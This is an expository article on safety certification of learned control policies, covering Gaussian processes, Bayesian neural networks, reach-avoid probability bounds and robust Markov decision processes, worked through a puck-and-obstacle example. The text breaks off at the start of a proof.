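# Safety certification of learned control policies using uncertainty-aware probabilistic models

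## Learned models, policies and what a safety certificate says

A control policy is a rule that picks an action based on the current state of a system, such as how hard to brake or which way to steer. One common way to learn a policy from data is to learn a model of the system first and then search for a policy that does well in the model. Certifying that policy as safe means proving, under stated assumptions, that with at least a specified probability (0.9, say) it brings the system to its goal without passing through an unsafe state. This is a stricter standard than doing well on average. When the model is learned from data, the proof has to account for any randomness in the system and any uncertainty about which model is right.

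Safety certification of learned control policies draws on control theory, machine learning and formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses models of systems to prove their properties. These fields variously call the rule that chooses a system's actions a "policy", "controller" or "strategy".

### A puck, a goal and an obstacle

The main test case in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) is a puck that must reach a region on the far side of a flat table, with an obstacle directly in the way. The problem is small enough to follow by hand.

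The *state* of the puck at step k, written x(k), consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. It includes velocity because a puck beside the obstacle is in much more danger when moving towards it than when at rest. The *action* u(k) is a force with two components, each between −1 and 1. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state, and this assignment may change from step to step. The *horizon* N is the number of steps within which the puck must arrive.

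With a step of length h, a mass m and a friction coefficient b, the puck moves as follows:

position(k+1) = position(k) + h · velocity(k)

velocity(k+1) = (1 − hb/m) · velocity(k) + (h/m) · u(k)

Wicker and colleagues set h = 0.35, m = 5 and b = 1, so the puck loses 7 per cent of its velocity at each step and a full push adds only 0.07. Momentum makes the task awkward. A puck travelling at speed 0.5 needs about six steps of full braking to stop and covers more than half a unit of length while stopping, so it is too late for a policy to react once the obstacle is near.

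The learner does not have these equations. It has a record of transitions (state, action, next state) and has to infer a dynamics model from them. The general form is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + noise, with u(k) = π(x(k), k)

where f is the unknown dynamics function and the noise is usually Gaussian with mean zero, drawn afresh at each step. The two equations together form a *closed loop*: the state determines the action, and the action helps to determine the next state. A small error in one prediction therefore shifts the next action as well as the next state, and the shifts can build up over the horizon.

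### Random pushes and unknown friction

If draughts in the room push the puck about, two launches from the same state with the same control forces end in different places. This randomness in the system itself is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. More data will show how strong the draughts tend to be, but it won't make the next one predictable.

Friction, by contrast, has one value, which the learner does not know. This ignorance about which dynamics are the true ones is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and enough data would remove it. Until then, it can greatly affect predictions. A puck that glides without any force travels a total distance of m·v/b before it stops, where v is its initial speed. With m = 5 and v = 0.5, it travels 2.5 units if b is 1 and 5 units if b is 0.5. After a few noisy runs, both values of b might still be plausible.

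In the general equation, the noise term represents aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about f is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty also varies from place to place. If the training data include a hundred observations of the puck in the middle of the table and none in the far corner, uncertainty about f should be fairly low in the middle and high in the corner. Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks can represent this variation, which an ordinary curve fit cannot.

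### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review its use for learning dynamics. Write z for a state and action together. Before any data arrive, the user chooses a kernel, a function that fixes how strongly the values of f at two inputs go together. The usual choice is

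κ(z, z′) = λ exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here λ is the variance of f before any data, and the length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the value at one tells us little about the value at the other. Now suppose we have n observed inputs with outputs y, each with noise variance σ². At a new input z, the posterior distribution of f(z), meaning its distribution once we take the data into account, is Gaussian with

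mean: μ(z) = κ(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: s²(z) = κ(z, z) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ κ(z)

The vector κ(z) holds the kernel values between z and each observed input, K is the matrix of kernel values among the observed inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is its prior value λ minus a term that is larger when observed inputs lie close to z.

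For example, after a single observation with λ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the posterior variance is about 0.01 at the observed input, 0.64 one length-scale away and above 0.999 three length-scales away, where it is almost back to its prior value. This variance measures epistemic uncertainty about f. The variance of the predicted next state also includes the aleatoric term σ².

For the puck we would fit four GPs, one for each component of the state, each with six inputs (four for the state and two for the force). Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, train such models to predict the change in the state rather than the next state, so that far from the data the mean prediction is that the state stays the same instead of jumping to zero.

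The formulas take λ, ℓ and σ² as given. In practice people estimate them by maximising the probability of the observed data, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can get stuck in poor local solutions. A badly chosen length-scale gives a variance that looks exact but is wrong. Even with λ, ℓ and σ² given, the band μ(z) ± 2s(z) contains f(z) with a posterior probability of about 95 per cent only at any one input. Safety proofs generally need error bounds that hold at all inputs simultaneously, which requires a wider band.

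### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network computes a prediction f(x, u; w) from a state, an action and a list w of weights. Ordinary training returns one w. A *Bayesian neural network* (BNN) has a probability distribution over w instead. The user starts from a prior p(w), and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior given the data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Weights that explain the observed transitions well gain probability and the others lose it. Many very different weight vectors may survive. To predict the next state x′, one averages over all of them, which gives the *posterior predictive distribution*:

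p(x′ | x, u, D) = ∫ N(x′ ; f(x, u; w), σ²I) p(w | D) dw

N is the Gaussian density of x′ with mean f(x, u; w) and variance σ² in each component. Sampling x′ means drawing weights from the posterior, running the network and adding noise. The result includes both aleatoric uncertainty, as σ², and epistemic uncertainty, as the disagreement between the predictions of different weights.

Unlike the GP formulas, this integral and the posterior have no closed form. Even the small network that Wicker and colleagues use for the puck, with one hidden layer of 50 units, has over 500 weights to integrate over, so researchers approximate both the integral and the posterior.

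*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* generates a long chain of weight vectors whose distribution approaches the posterior, and keeps a sample of them. It makes no assumption about the posterior's shape but takes a lot of computation. *Variational inference* fits a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian, as closely as possible to the posterior. It scales better to large networks but tends to underestimate the uncertainty. An *ensemble* is a set of networks with different weights, and the spread of their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues draw an ensemble from the posterior when they train a neural network policy.

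### The reach-avoid probability and its lower bound

What should the puck do? Reach the goal within N steps, and stay clear of the obstacle and the table's edge until then. This is a *reach-avoid specification*. Let G be the goal region and S the safe region outside it. For a puck that starts in state x₀ and follows the policy π, the probability of success is

P(x₀) = Pr( for some k ≤ N: x(k) ∈ G, and x(j) ∈ S for every j < k | x(0) = x₀, π )

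A run fails if the puck leaves S or time runs out before it reaches G. Nothing after the first visit to G affects the result, so a run still succeeds if the puck passes through the goal and slides off the table. The formula also uses the puck's position only at whole steps. At speed 0.5 the puck moves 0.175 units between steps, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle without any x(j) lying inside the obstacle. The specification has to allow for this, for instance by making the obstacle larger than it really is.

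Nobody can compute P(x₀) exactly for a BNN, but one can compute a provable lower bound on it. A *certificate* is such a bound, and its value at a starting state is the *certified probability* there. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate in its simplest form, as any bounded function v with P(x₀) ≥ v(x₀). Some certificates cover all trajectories that start in an initial set, as in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026).

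Under this definition, the function that equals zero everywhere is a valid certificate, even though it gives no information about P(x₀). A useful method therefore needs a bound that is both correct and close enough to P(x₀) to be informative.

If the certified probability at some state is 0.9, a puck that starts there and follows this policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9, and possibly 0.99, provided that the model and the other assumptions of the proof hold. A certified probability of 0.2 means that the method could prove no more than 0.2, and the puck may succeed more often than that. The value may be low because the policy is bad or because the proof is too conservative, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

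The puck experiments show that a certified probability can be far below the success rate in simulation. For a policy learned without regard to certification, Wicker and colleagues found that 78.9 per cent of 500 simulated runs met the specification. The certified probability, which they compute by working backward from the goal, averaged 0.212 over the whole state space and was above zero in only 63.9 per cent of states. The looseness of the proof explains at most part of this difference, because the average includes states from which no policy could do much, such as a puck about to hit the obstacle at full speed, and the simulated runs need not start in such states.

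Wicker and colleagues state that their results are valid with respect to a specific BNN posterior. Retraining the network with a different inference method changes the posterior, and with it the posterior predictive distribution, so the old certificate no longer applies. The guarantee is a theorem about the learned model, and it holds for the real puck only to the extent that the model describes the puck's behavior accurately.

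### Why not just simulate?

Simulation takes little computation and can tightly bound a policy's failure probability from a single starting state. If the policy succeeds in all 500 runs from that state, its failure probability there is below about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is often far tighter than any certificate will provide.

But that figure applies only to the state the runs started from. A puck that starts slightly further to the left may go round the obstacle on the other side, where the gap is narrower, and the 500 runs contain no information about that case. The policy that Wicker and colleagues learn for this obstacle is a table with 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 cells, or 30,625. Simulating 500 runs from one state in each cell would take more than 15 million runs and still leave infinitely many states in each cell untested. A certificate for a cell covers every state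 in it, because the proof bounds the worst case over the whole cell.

A weaker guarantee bounds how often the method errs over a distribution of starting states, using a random sample from that distribution. *From Global to Local* (2026) guarantees with confidence 1 − β that the certificate wrongly classifies an unsafe state as safe with probability at most ε under the sampling distribution. *Confidence* here is the probability, over the samples drawn, that this bound holds. Some states may still be misclassified, and the guarantee does not identify them.

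All of this assumes that the simulator is right. If the simulator is itself a model learned from data, it may be wrong in ways that more runs cannot correct. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, illustrate this with a handful of transitions from a one-dimensional system. Several quite different curves pass through the points. If one of them is used for long-term prediction, its values outside the region of the data are essentially arbitrary, yet "claimed with full confidence". Deisenroth and Rasmussen call the underlying mistake *model bias*, the assumption that the learned model resembles the real system closely enough. It is worst when data are scarce because, as *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) points out, more dynamics models remain plausible when there are fewer observations.

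Suppose, in the puck example, that friction b = 1 fits the data best but b = 0.5 remains plausible, and that a policy lets the puck glide towards the obstacle at speed 0.5 from three units away. In the best-fit model the puck stops after 2.5 units, so the policy looks safe. With b = 0.5 the puck would need 5 units to stop, so it would hit the obstacle. Even a million runs of the best-fit model would not reveal this, because they all use b = 1. Searching for a good policy inside the model increases the risk, because the highest-scoring of thousands of candidates will include some whose high scores come only from errors in the model.

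A probabilistic model also has to carry its uncertainty from one prediction step to the next. After one step the predicted state is a distribution, which the model must take as its next input. The exact result is intractable, so PILCO, the method of Deisenroth and Rasmussen, replaces it at every step with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, a technique called *moment matching*. Deisenroth and colleagues compared moment matching with a cruder approximation that often makes the predicted distribution too narrow. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, moment matching led to a working policy in about 95 per cent of test runs and the cruder method in about 83 per cent. They attributed the difference largely to underestimated variances. The experiment suggests that overconfidence is harmful over a long horizon, although it measured success at learning rather than safety.

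Moment matching can fail too. *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which any state between −1 and 1 shrinks towards zero and any state further out stays where it is. If the starting state is Gaussian around zero with variance 0.6, about a fifth of runs start outside that range and remain there, yet moment matching predicts a variance that falls almost to zero. Polymenakos and colleagues instead compute a region around the prediction at each step that provably contains the GP's trajectories with probability at least 1 − ε. They tested the method on a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The regions were meant to contain at least 90 per cent of runs, and 91.6 per cent of 1,000 runs of the actual system stayed inside. The proof assumes that the true dynamics are a sample from the GP,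 so it does not apply when the GP is the wrong model for the system.

### From known models to learned ones

The probabilistic theory is older than its use with learned models. In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, considered how probable it is that a system reaches a set of states, rather than only whether it can. They defined a system as safe with probability at least 1 − ε from a given start and showed how to compute both that probability and the policy that maximises it, using the heating of two rooms as an example. Their specification was only to stay in a safe set. In 2011 Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues, in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, treated the reach-avoid problem against a hostile opponent. Both papers assumed that the model was given. PILCO, also from 2011,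 learned a GP model from scratch and balanced a real pole on a cart after 17.5 seconds of experience, but it minimised an expected cost and gave no safety guarantee. In 2020 Polymenakos and colleagues brought work on safety guarantees and work on learned models closer together with their guaranteed regions for repeated GP predictions. A year later Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave the first such certificates for BNN dynamics, on problems that included a car model with 25 dimensions. Their 2023 article, the source of the puck figures above, added new algorithms for finding policies with a higher certified probability.

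## Whether the unknown part stays fixed or is redrawn at every step

The puck's friction, b, stays the same throughout a run. Wicker and colleagues certify a process in which the network's weights are redrawn from the posterior at every step. They write in their 2023 article that the weights "are not kept fixed during each trajectory", and note that this is common in the literature. For the puck, this would mean that the friction changes at random from one step to the next.

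Whether the unknown part stays fixed or is redrawn makes no difference over a single step, because the posterior predictive distribution of x(1) is the same either way. From the second step on, the choice can matter a great deal, and the wrong one can make the safety estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Errors in both directions

A vehicle without steering starts at x = 0 in a corridor and must keep |x| ≤ 3 for 10 steps. A steady wind moves it by 1 at every step, always in the same direction, but the learner does not know which direction and gives each a probability of one half. The vehicle leaves the corridor at step 4 in either case, so its survival probability is 0. If the calculation redraws the direction at every step, the motion becomes a random walk, and 560 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of moves stay inside the corridor. The calculation then wrongly gives a survival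 probability of about 0.55.

Suppose the learner has two candidate models, one with credence 0.9, in which the policy is always safe, and one with credence 0.1, in which it fails at once. One of them is true for the whole run, so the policy survives with probability 0.9. If the model is instead redrawn at every step, the policy survives 10 steps only if the safe model is drawn all ten times, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

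The wind's pushes add up in the state. A fixed wind always pushes the same way, while redrawn pushes partly cancel, so redrawing hides the danger. In the two-model case nothing accumulates, and redrawing only gives the bad model ten chances to appear instead of one. Cases like this have a general rule. If candidate i has credence c(i) and lets the policy survive each step with probability s(i), whatever the state, then

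fixed: Σ c(i) · s(i)ᴺ

redrawn: ( Σ c(i) · s(i) )ᴺ

and the fixed value is never the smaller of the two, by Jensen's inequality. Once the danger depends on the state, as it does for almost any physical system, this ordering can break down.

The puck can show both errors. Ignoring random pushes, a puck that starts at speed 0.5 glides 2.5 units if b = 1 and 5 units if b = 0.5. If b is fixed and the two values are equally likely, the real probability of hitting an obstacle 3 or 4 units away is one half. If b is instead redrawn at every step, the distance averages 3.3 units with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. The calculated probability of a collision is then above 0.9 for an obstacle 3 units away and almost zero for one 4 units away. Therefore, no fixed correction would turn a redrawn probability into a safe one.

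### The correlation between steps

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, study the problem on a system with one state variable:

x(k+1) = 0.95 · x(k) + θ + w(k)

Here w(k) is fresh Gaussian noise and θ is an unknown offset, Gaussian with mean zero. If θ is constant, the state settles around θ / (1 − 0.95) = 20θ, so the offset contributes a long-run spread of 20 standard deviations of θ. If θ is redrawn independently at every step, the variances of its contributions add, and the long-run spread is 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2 standard deviations. After 10 steps, the spread is already 8.0 standard deviations for a constant θ, compared with 2.6 for a redrawn one.

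Treating a constant θ as if it were redrawn at every step can make safety margins far too narrow. Ignoring w, a margin of three standard deviations of the state on either side should cover 99.7 per cent of cases. Computed with redrawing, that margin is 9.6 standard deviations of θ on each side. If θ is actually constant, the state falls outside the margin in about 63 per cent of cases.

In a Gaussian process, redrawing corresponds to deleting part of a covariance matrix. The posterior covariance between the values of f at two inputs is

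c(z, z′) = κ(z, z′) − κ(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ κ(z′)

which equals the variance s²(z) when z = z′. Leaving out the actions, the covariance matrix for three predicted states, as Hewing and colleagues write it, is

```
s²(x0) + σ²    c(x0, x1)      c(x0, x2)
c(x1, x0)      s²(x1) + σ²    c(x1, x2)
c(x2, x0)      c(x2, x1)      s²(x2) + σ²
```

The usual approximation keeps only the diagonal:

```
s²(x0) + σ²    0              0
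0              s²(x1) + σ²    0
0              0              s²(x2) + σ²
```

When the state has several components, each entry is a block. The off-diagonal blocks are there because the same function f produces all the steps. If f lies above its mean at x0, it probably does at a nearby x1 too. How much these blocks matter depends on the length-scale. Hewing and colleagues match the constant offset to a GP with length-scale 10 and the redrawn offset to one with length-scale 0.1, where the function's values at successive states are nearly uncorrelated. Redrawing is a fair approximation for a function that varies this quickly, but friction and mass don't vary like that.

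The full matrix is awkward to use because its entries depend on the states x0, x1 and x2, which it is also used to predict. To sample a trajectory correctly, Hewing and colleagues draw x1, treat the transition from x0 to x1 as one more observation, update the GP, draw x2, and so on. The computation required grows with the cube of the horizon. They also propose a faster approximation that linearises the dynamics around the mean trajectory, for which the computation grows with the square. This approximation was almost perfect when the unknown quantity was the offset, but had significant errors when it was the factor multiplying x(k).

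One might hope that smaller time steps would help. They make things worse, as Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show for the equation dx/dt = −a·x + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. The long-run variance of x is β/a². Simulating with steps of length h and treating the state and the model as independent at each step gives instead

(β/a²) · ah / (2 − ah)

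With ah = 0.1 this is about 5 per cent of the correct variance, and with ah = 0.01 it is 0.5 per cent. More steps mean more independent draws of B, which average out. The recursion omits the covariance between the state and B, which is zero at the start and grows towards β/a as B affects the state. Adding this covariance gives the correct variance.

Ridderbusch and colleagues conclude that earlier multi-step predictions by moment matching, the technique used in PILCO, probably underestimated the uncertainty. Hewing and colleagues also list theoretical analyses that rest on the independence assumption, including the one behind the guaranteed regions of Polymenakos and colleagues.

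People redraw the weights at every step mostly because it makes the mathematics tractable. If the weights stay fixed, every transition is evidence about them, so the distribution of the next state depends on the whole path so far. In the two-model example, surviving a single step proves that the safe model is the true one. Redrawing discards this evidence and leaves a Markov process, in which the distribution of the next state depends on the past only through the current state. A calculation that works backward from the goal can then handle each state separately. The exact alternative is to make the belief about the dynamics part of the state. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that planning in such models becomes intractable outside narrow special cases.

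### Three kinds of guarantee

Let P_f(x₀) be the probability of success when f is the true dynamics function throughout the run. Researchers prove three kinds of statement about P_f(x₀), and an abstract can summarize any of them as "safe with probability 0.9".

A *posterior-average* guarantee bounds the mean of P_f(x₀) over the posterior:

∫ P_f(x₀) p(f | D) df ≥ p

Wicker and colleagues bound the version of this integral in which the unknown part is redrawn at every step. Even when the unknown part stays fixed, an average of 0.9 can mean that the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time in every plausible model, or that it always succeeds in nine models out of ten and never in the tenth. If someone runs a thousand identical pucks on the same table, about a hundred fail in the first case, whereas in the second there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them fail.

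A *confidence* guarantee is about the true dynamics f* alone:

Pr( P_f*(x₀) ≥ p ) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is usually over the data the learner might have collected. A typical proof constructs a set of models that contains f* with probability at least 1 − δ, then bounds P_f(x₀) from below for every f in the set. For GPs, the set can be all functions within the wider band that covers every input simultaneously. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that the band's width depends on a constant that usually involves unknown quantities. In practice, people tend to choose this constant heuristically, so the reliability of the stated confidence depends on that choice.

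Because the band covers all inputs at once, the proof has to count its probability of failure only once. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), one such bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and every later claim holds with that same probability, however long the trajectory. If each of 50 steps had a separate bound with a failure probability of 0.01, the probability that at least one failed could be as high as 0.5.

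A *share-of-models* guarantee allows a stated fraction of the posterior to be exceptions:

Pr( P_f(x₀) ≥ p ) ≥ 1 − ε, with f drawn from the posterior

In the two-model example, the policy is certain to succeed under a model with posterior probability 0.9, and the statement does not cover the remaining 0.1. One can estimate such a probability by sampling whole functions from the posterior and testing the policy on each, but the estimate then has its own confidence level.

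A share-of-models guarantee implies a posterior average of at least (1 − ε)·p. The reverse inference is weaker. If the average is q, then by Markov's inequality the share of models with a success probability below p is at most (1 − q)/(1 − p). An average of 0.99 therefore allows up to a tenth of the models to fall below 0.9.

### When confidence and probability multiply

Suppose a set of models has posterior probability 0.95, and the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 in every model in the set. Then a single run succeeds with probability at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The bound needs no independence assumption, because the 0.9 holds whichever model in the set is true.

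The product, 0.855, applies to one run. For ten runs of the same puck from the same state, with fresh noise each time, the probability that all succeed is at least 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.33. Raising 0.855 to the tenth power gives only 0.21, because it counts the uncertainty about the model ten times even though all ten runs share the same friction. The long-run success rate is at least 0.9 if the true model lies in the set but could be zero if it lies outside, so 0.855 is not a forecast of that rate.

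Confidence over data sets needs more care, because once the data are collected, the true model is either in the set of models or not. If p is 0.9 for every possible data set, the product still describes the whole procedure of collecting data, certifying and running once. Usually, though, the certified value depends on the data, and people deploy the policy only if the value is high. For example, 50 of 1,000 equally likely data sets might give a set of models that misses the true one. If the method certifies at least 0.9 on only 100 data sets, those 100 could include all 50 bad ones. Half of the deployed policies would then have an invalid certificate, even though the 95 per cent confidence level is correct.

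### An adversary who may change the model

A worst-case bound avoids the choice between keeping the unknown part fixed and redrawing it at every step. The theory uses *Markov decision processes* (MDPs) with finitely many states and actions, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. A *robust* MDP replaces P with a set 𝒫 of candidate transition functions. The policy's value is what it achieves when an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the worst candidate.

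Two rules limit what nature may do, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain in a survey. One is about time. Under *static* uncertainty, nature has to repeat its choice whenever the same state and action come up again. Under *dynamic* uncertainty it may choose afresh every time. The other rule is about links between different states and actions. The set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if it has none, so that nature's choice at one state and action never restricts its choice at another:

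𝒫 = product of 𝒫(s, a) over all states s and actions a

The set is (s,a)-rectangular if each transition probability simply lies in its own interval, but not if one probability must always be twice another from a different state.

The same friction b acts everywhere on the table, which links all the states and makes the true set of candidates non-rectangular. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from a situation of this kind, with one true but unknown parameter value behind all the transition probabilities. Static uncertainty by itself does not keep friction constant across the table. A rectangular set lets b differ from cell to cell, and a puck crossing the table seldom visits the same cell twice, so requiring nature to repeat its choice on a return visit hardly restricts it. A *multi-environment* MDP does describe the fixed case, because it is a finite list of complete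 models from which nature picks one at the start and must stay with it.

Most methods give up the links between states and actions because they are hard to compute with. For discounted rewards, Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time for convex (s,a)-rectangular sets and is NP-hard for non-rectangular ones. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind robust value iteration, is in general compatible only with (s,a)-rectangular sets and sets that allow links between actions at the same state but not between states.

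Ignoring the links between steps is safe. An adversary who may change the model at every step may also keep it fixed, so its worst result is at least as bad for the policy as any fixed model or random redrawing within the set. A lower bound that holds against this adversary therefore covers both cases, for reach-avoid probabilities as well as rewards. In the corridor, the worst case over both winds is 0, which is correct. With the two candidate models, the worst case over both is also 0, which is valid but useless. If the set contains only the safe model, which has posterior probability 0.9, the bound is 1. Multiplying the two gives 0.9, which is the true value, whereas redrawing the model at every step gave 0.35.

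*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes (Grand-Clément, 2026), identifies the enlarged set for discounted rewards. If the adversary sees the current state and action before choosing a model at each step, the worst result it can cause for a policy that depends only on the current state equals the result under the worst fixed model in the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing 𝒫. Static and dynamic uncertainty therefore give the same value when the set is already (s,a)-rectangular. The conservatism comes from the models added to make the set rectangular.

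Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a reward for each step that does not change the state. One candidate model always leads to the first state, the other always leads to the second, and the set also contains every mixture of the two. An adversary who alternates between the models forces a change at every step, so the total reward is zero. Under any fixed mixture, the state stays the same in at least half of all steps in the long run. A rectangular adversary can similarly make the table slippery where the puck has to brake and sticky where it has to move fast, although no real table with a single friction value is both.

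### When the environment is not an opponent

Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) argue in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that pure worst-case reasoning can be too conservative and can also fail to determine which policy to choose. They give the example of a drone flying in wind, which does not act as an adversary. In their smallest example, one action leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0 and both actions are worthless, so every policy is optimal by the robust criterion, even though the second action is better for every other value of ξ.

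They therefore look for a policy that is optimal in the worst case and not *dominated*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. They prove that such policies always exist when the set has no links between states, and that finding one takes little more computation than the standard method. The method only chooses among policies with the same optimal worst-case value, so that value and any certificate based on it do not change.

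Engelen and colleagues go further, using the fact that fixed dynamics can be learned during operation. They compute several policies in advance, each suited to a different part of the uncertainty set, and choose among them as observations come in. In their example, an actuator has an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1, and with calibration c it succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². They measure *regret*, the shortfall from the best available calibration for the true p. The best single choice, c = 1/2, has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Choosing among three calibrations reduces this to 1/16, and choosing among five reduces it to 1/64.

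These figures assume that the right calibration is already in use, and Engelen and colleagues separately assess what is lost while finding it. That loss could determine whether a controller meets a reach-avoid specification. An actuator that slips can be run again with another setting, but a puck that hits the obstacle while its controller is still estimating the friction has already failed.

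## Bounding the success probability backward from the goal

Redrawing the weights at every step makes the learned model a Markov process, so a puck's chance of success depends only on its current state and the number of steps left. This chance can be computed backward from the last step, when the puck is either in the goal or not. One step earlier, its chance depends only on where it might move next, and repeating the calculation gives its chance at the start. Wicker and colleagues compute their certificates this way, but replace each exact value with a provable lower bound.

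### The exact recursion

Let V(x, k) be the probability that a puck in state x at step k reaches the goal by step N without first leaving the safe region. At the last step,

V(x, N) = 1 if x is in G, and 0 otherwise

At every earlier step,

V(x, k) = 1 if x is in G

V(x, k) = 0 if x is in neither G nor S

V(x, k) = ∫ V(x′, k+1) p(x′ | x, π(x, k), D) dx′ if x is in S

The last line averages the next step's value over all possible next states x′, weighted by their posterior predictive density. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that V(x₀, 0) equals the reach-avoid probability P(x₀). The equality holds because a run currently in S succeeds exactly when it succeeds from its next state with one fewer step left.

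With finitely many states, the integral is a sum that one can work out by hand. Suppose a puck moves along a row of four cells: a drop, then A, then B, then the goal. From A it moves to B with probability 0.8 and falls off with probability 0.2. From B it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and slips back to A with probability 0.1. The values are then:

| Steps left | A | B | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
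| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.972 | 1 |

Each row follows from the one above. With three steps left, the value at B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.972, because a puck that slips back to A still has time for another attempt.

Working backward avoids having to propagate a distribution over states through the learned model, which PILCO did approximately with moment matching. The network's input is always a single state and an action, and the values at step k+1 contain all the information needed about the rest of the run. One backward pass also gives the value for every starting state, whereas a forward prediction must be repeated for each one.

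For a BNN, however, the integral in the recursion has no closed form. If we write out the predictive distribution, with γ for the noise, it becomes

V(x, k) = ∫ [ ∫ V(f(x, π(x, k); w) + γ, k+1) N(γ ; 0, σ²I) dγ ] p(w | D) dw

The outer integral has no closed form because it runs over all the weights, which affect f through a layer of nonlinear units. The function V(·, k+1) inside it comes from another such integral, so it has no closed form either. Sampling could estimate the integral at any one state, but the recursion needs its value at infinitely many states.

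### From states to cells

Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the goal and the safe region into small boxes, or cells, and compute a number L(q, k) for each cell q and step k that is a lower bound on V(x, k) for every state x in the cell. A cell that lies entirely in the goal gets the value 1 at every step. At step N, all other cells get 0. Any state outside the grid counts as a failure, so the grid has to cover every state that a successful run may pass through.

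To compute L(q, k) for a cell in the safe region, the method needs the values L(·, k+1) of all cells at the next step. It also needs a list of probability levels that divide the range from 0 to 1 into J bands:

0 = v(0) < v(1) < … < v(J) = 1

Now take one weight vector w. Starting from every state in q, and adding every noise value within a fixed range, the network with weights w produces a set of possible next states. These fall into several cells, and the lowest certified value among those cells is what w guarantees for the whole of q. The method assigns w to the band that contains this lowest value. Let M(j) be the posterior probability of all the weight vectors in band j, the one from v(j−1) to v(j). The bound is

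L(q, k) = ηⁿ · [ v(0)·M(1) + v(1)·M(2) + … + v(J−1)·M(J) ]

where n is the number of state variables and η is the probability that the noise in one variable stays within its range. Each band contributes its lower end times its posterior probability, and the lowest band contributes nothing because v(0) = 0.

The formal definition in Wicker and colleagues' paper is slightly stricter because it requires the values of all the next cells to fall in the same band. A weight vector whose next cells span two bands therefore counts toward neither. This condition isn't necessary for a lower bound, and their algorithm checks only the lower limit.

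The calculation has to use the lower end of each band, because a value between 0.5 and 0.9 is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5. Using the upper end would be unsound, because weight vectors that lead only to cells with value 0 belong to the lowest band and would contribute v(1) instead of 0. A puck that cannot reach the goal would then receive a positive certificate. Wicker and colleagues use the lower end in the equation that defines the bound but the upper end in their theorem on optimal policies, and their proof that the bound is valid switches between the two. The inconsistency is probably a slip in notation, since both of their printed algorithms use lower values.

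### One cell in numbers

Take a system with two state variables, η = 0.99 and the levels 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Suppose that, for a certain cell, 80 per cent of the posterior probability belongs to weights that send the whole cell to cells with certified values of 0.9 or more. For another 15 per cent, the worst next cell has a value between 0.5 and 0.9. For the last 5 per cent, some of the next states are unsafe. Then

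L = 0.99² × (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0 × 0.05) = 0.9801 × 0.795 ≈ 0.78

With the upper ends, the same calculation would give 0.9801 × 0.96, or about 0.94, which nothing in the example supports.

More levels give a tighter bound. If the cells in the first group all have certified values of at least 0.95, adding a level at 0.95 raises the result from 0.78 to about 0.82. With very many levels, each weight vector contributes almost exactly the lowest value it guarantees.

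### Why the bound is valid

Theorem 1 of Wicker and colleagues states that L(q, k) ≤ V(x, k) for every state x in q, provided that no weight vector is counted in more than one band. The proof, like the calculation, works backward from step N, where the claim holds because L is 1 only for cells that lie entirely in the goal. Suppose that the claim also holds at step k+1, and take any x in a safe cell q. The exact value V(x, k) is the double integral over weights and noise given above, and the bound follows from it in three steps.

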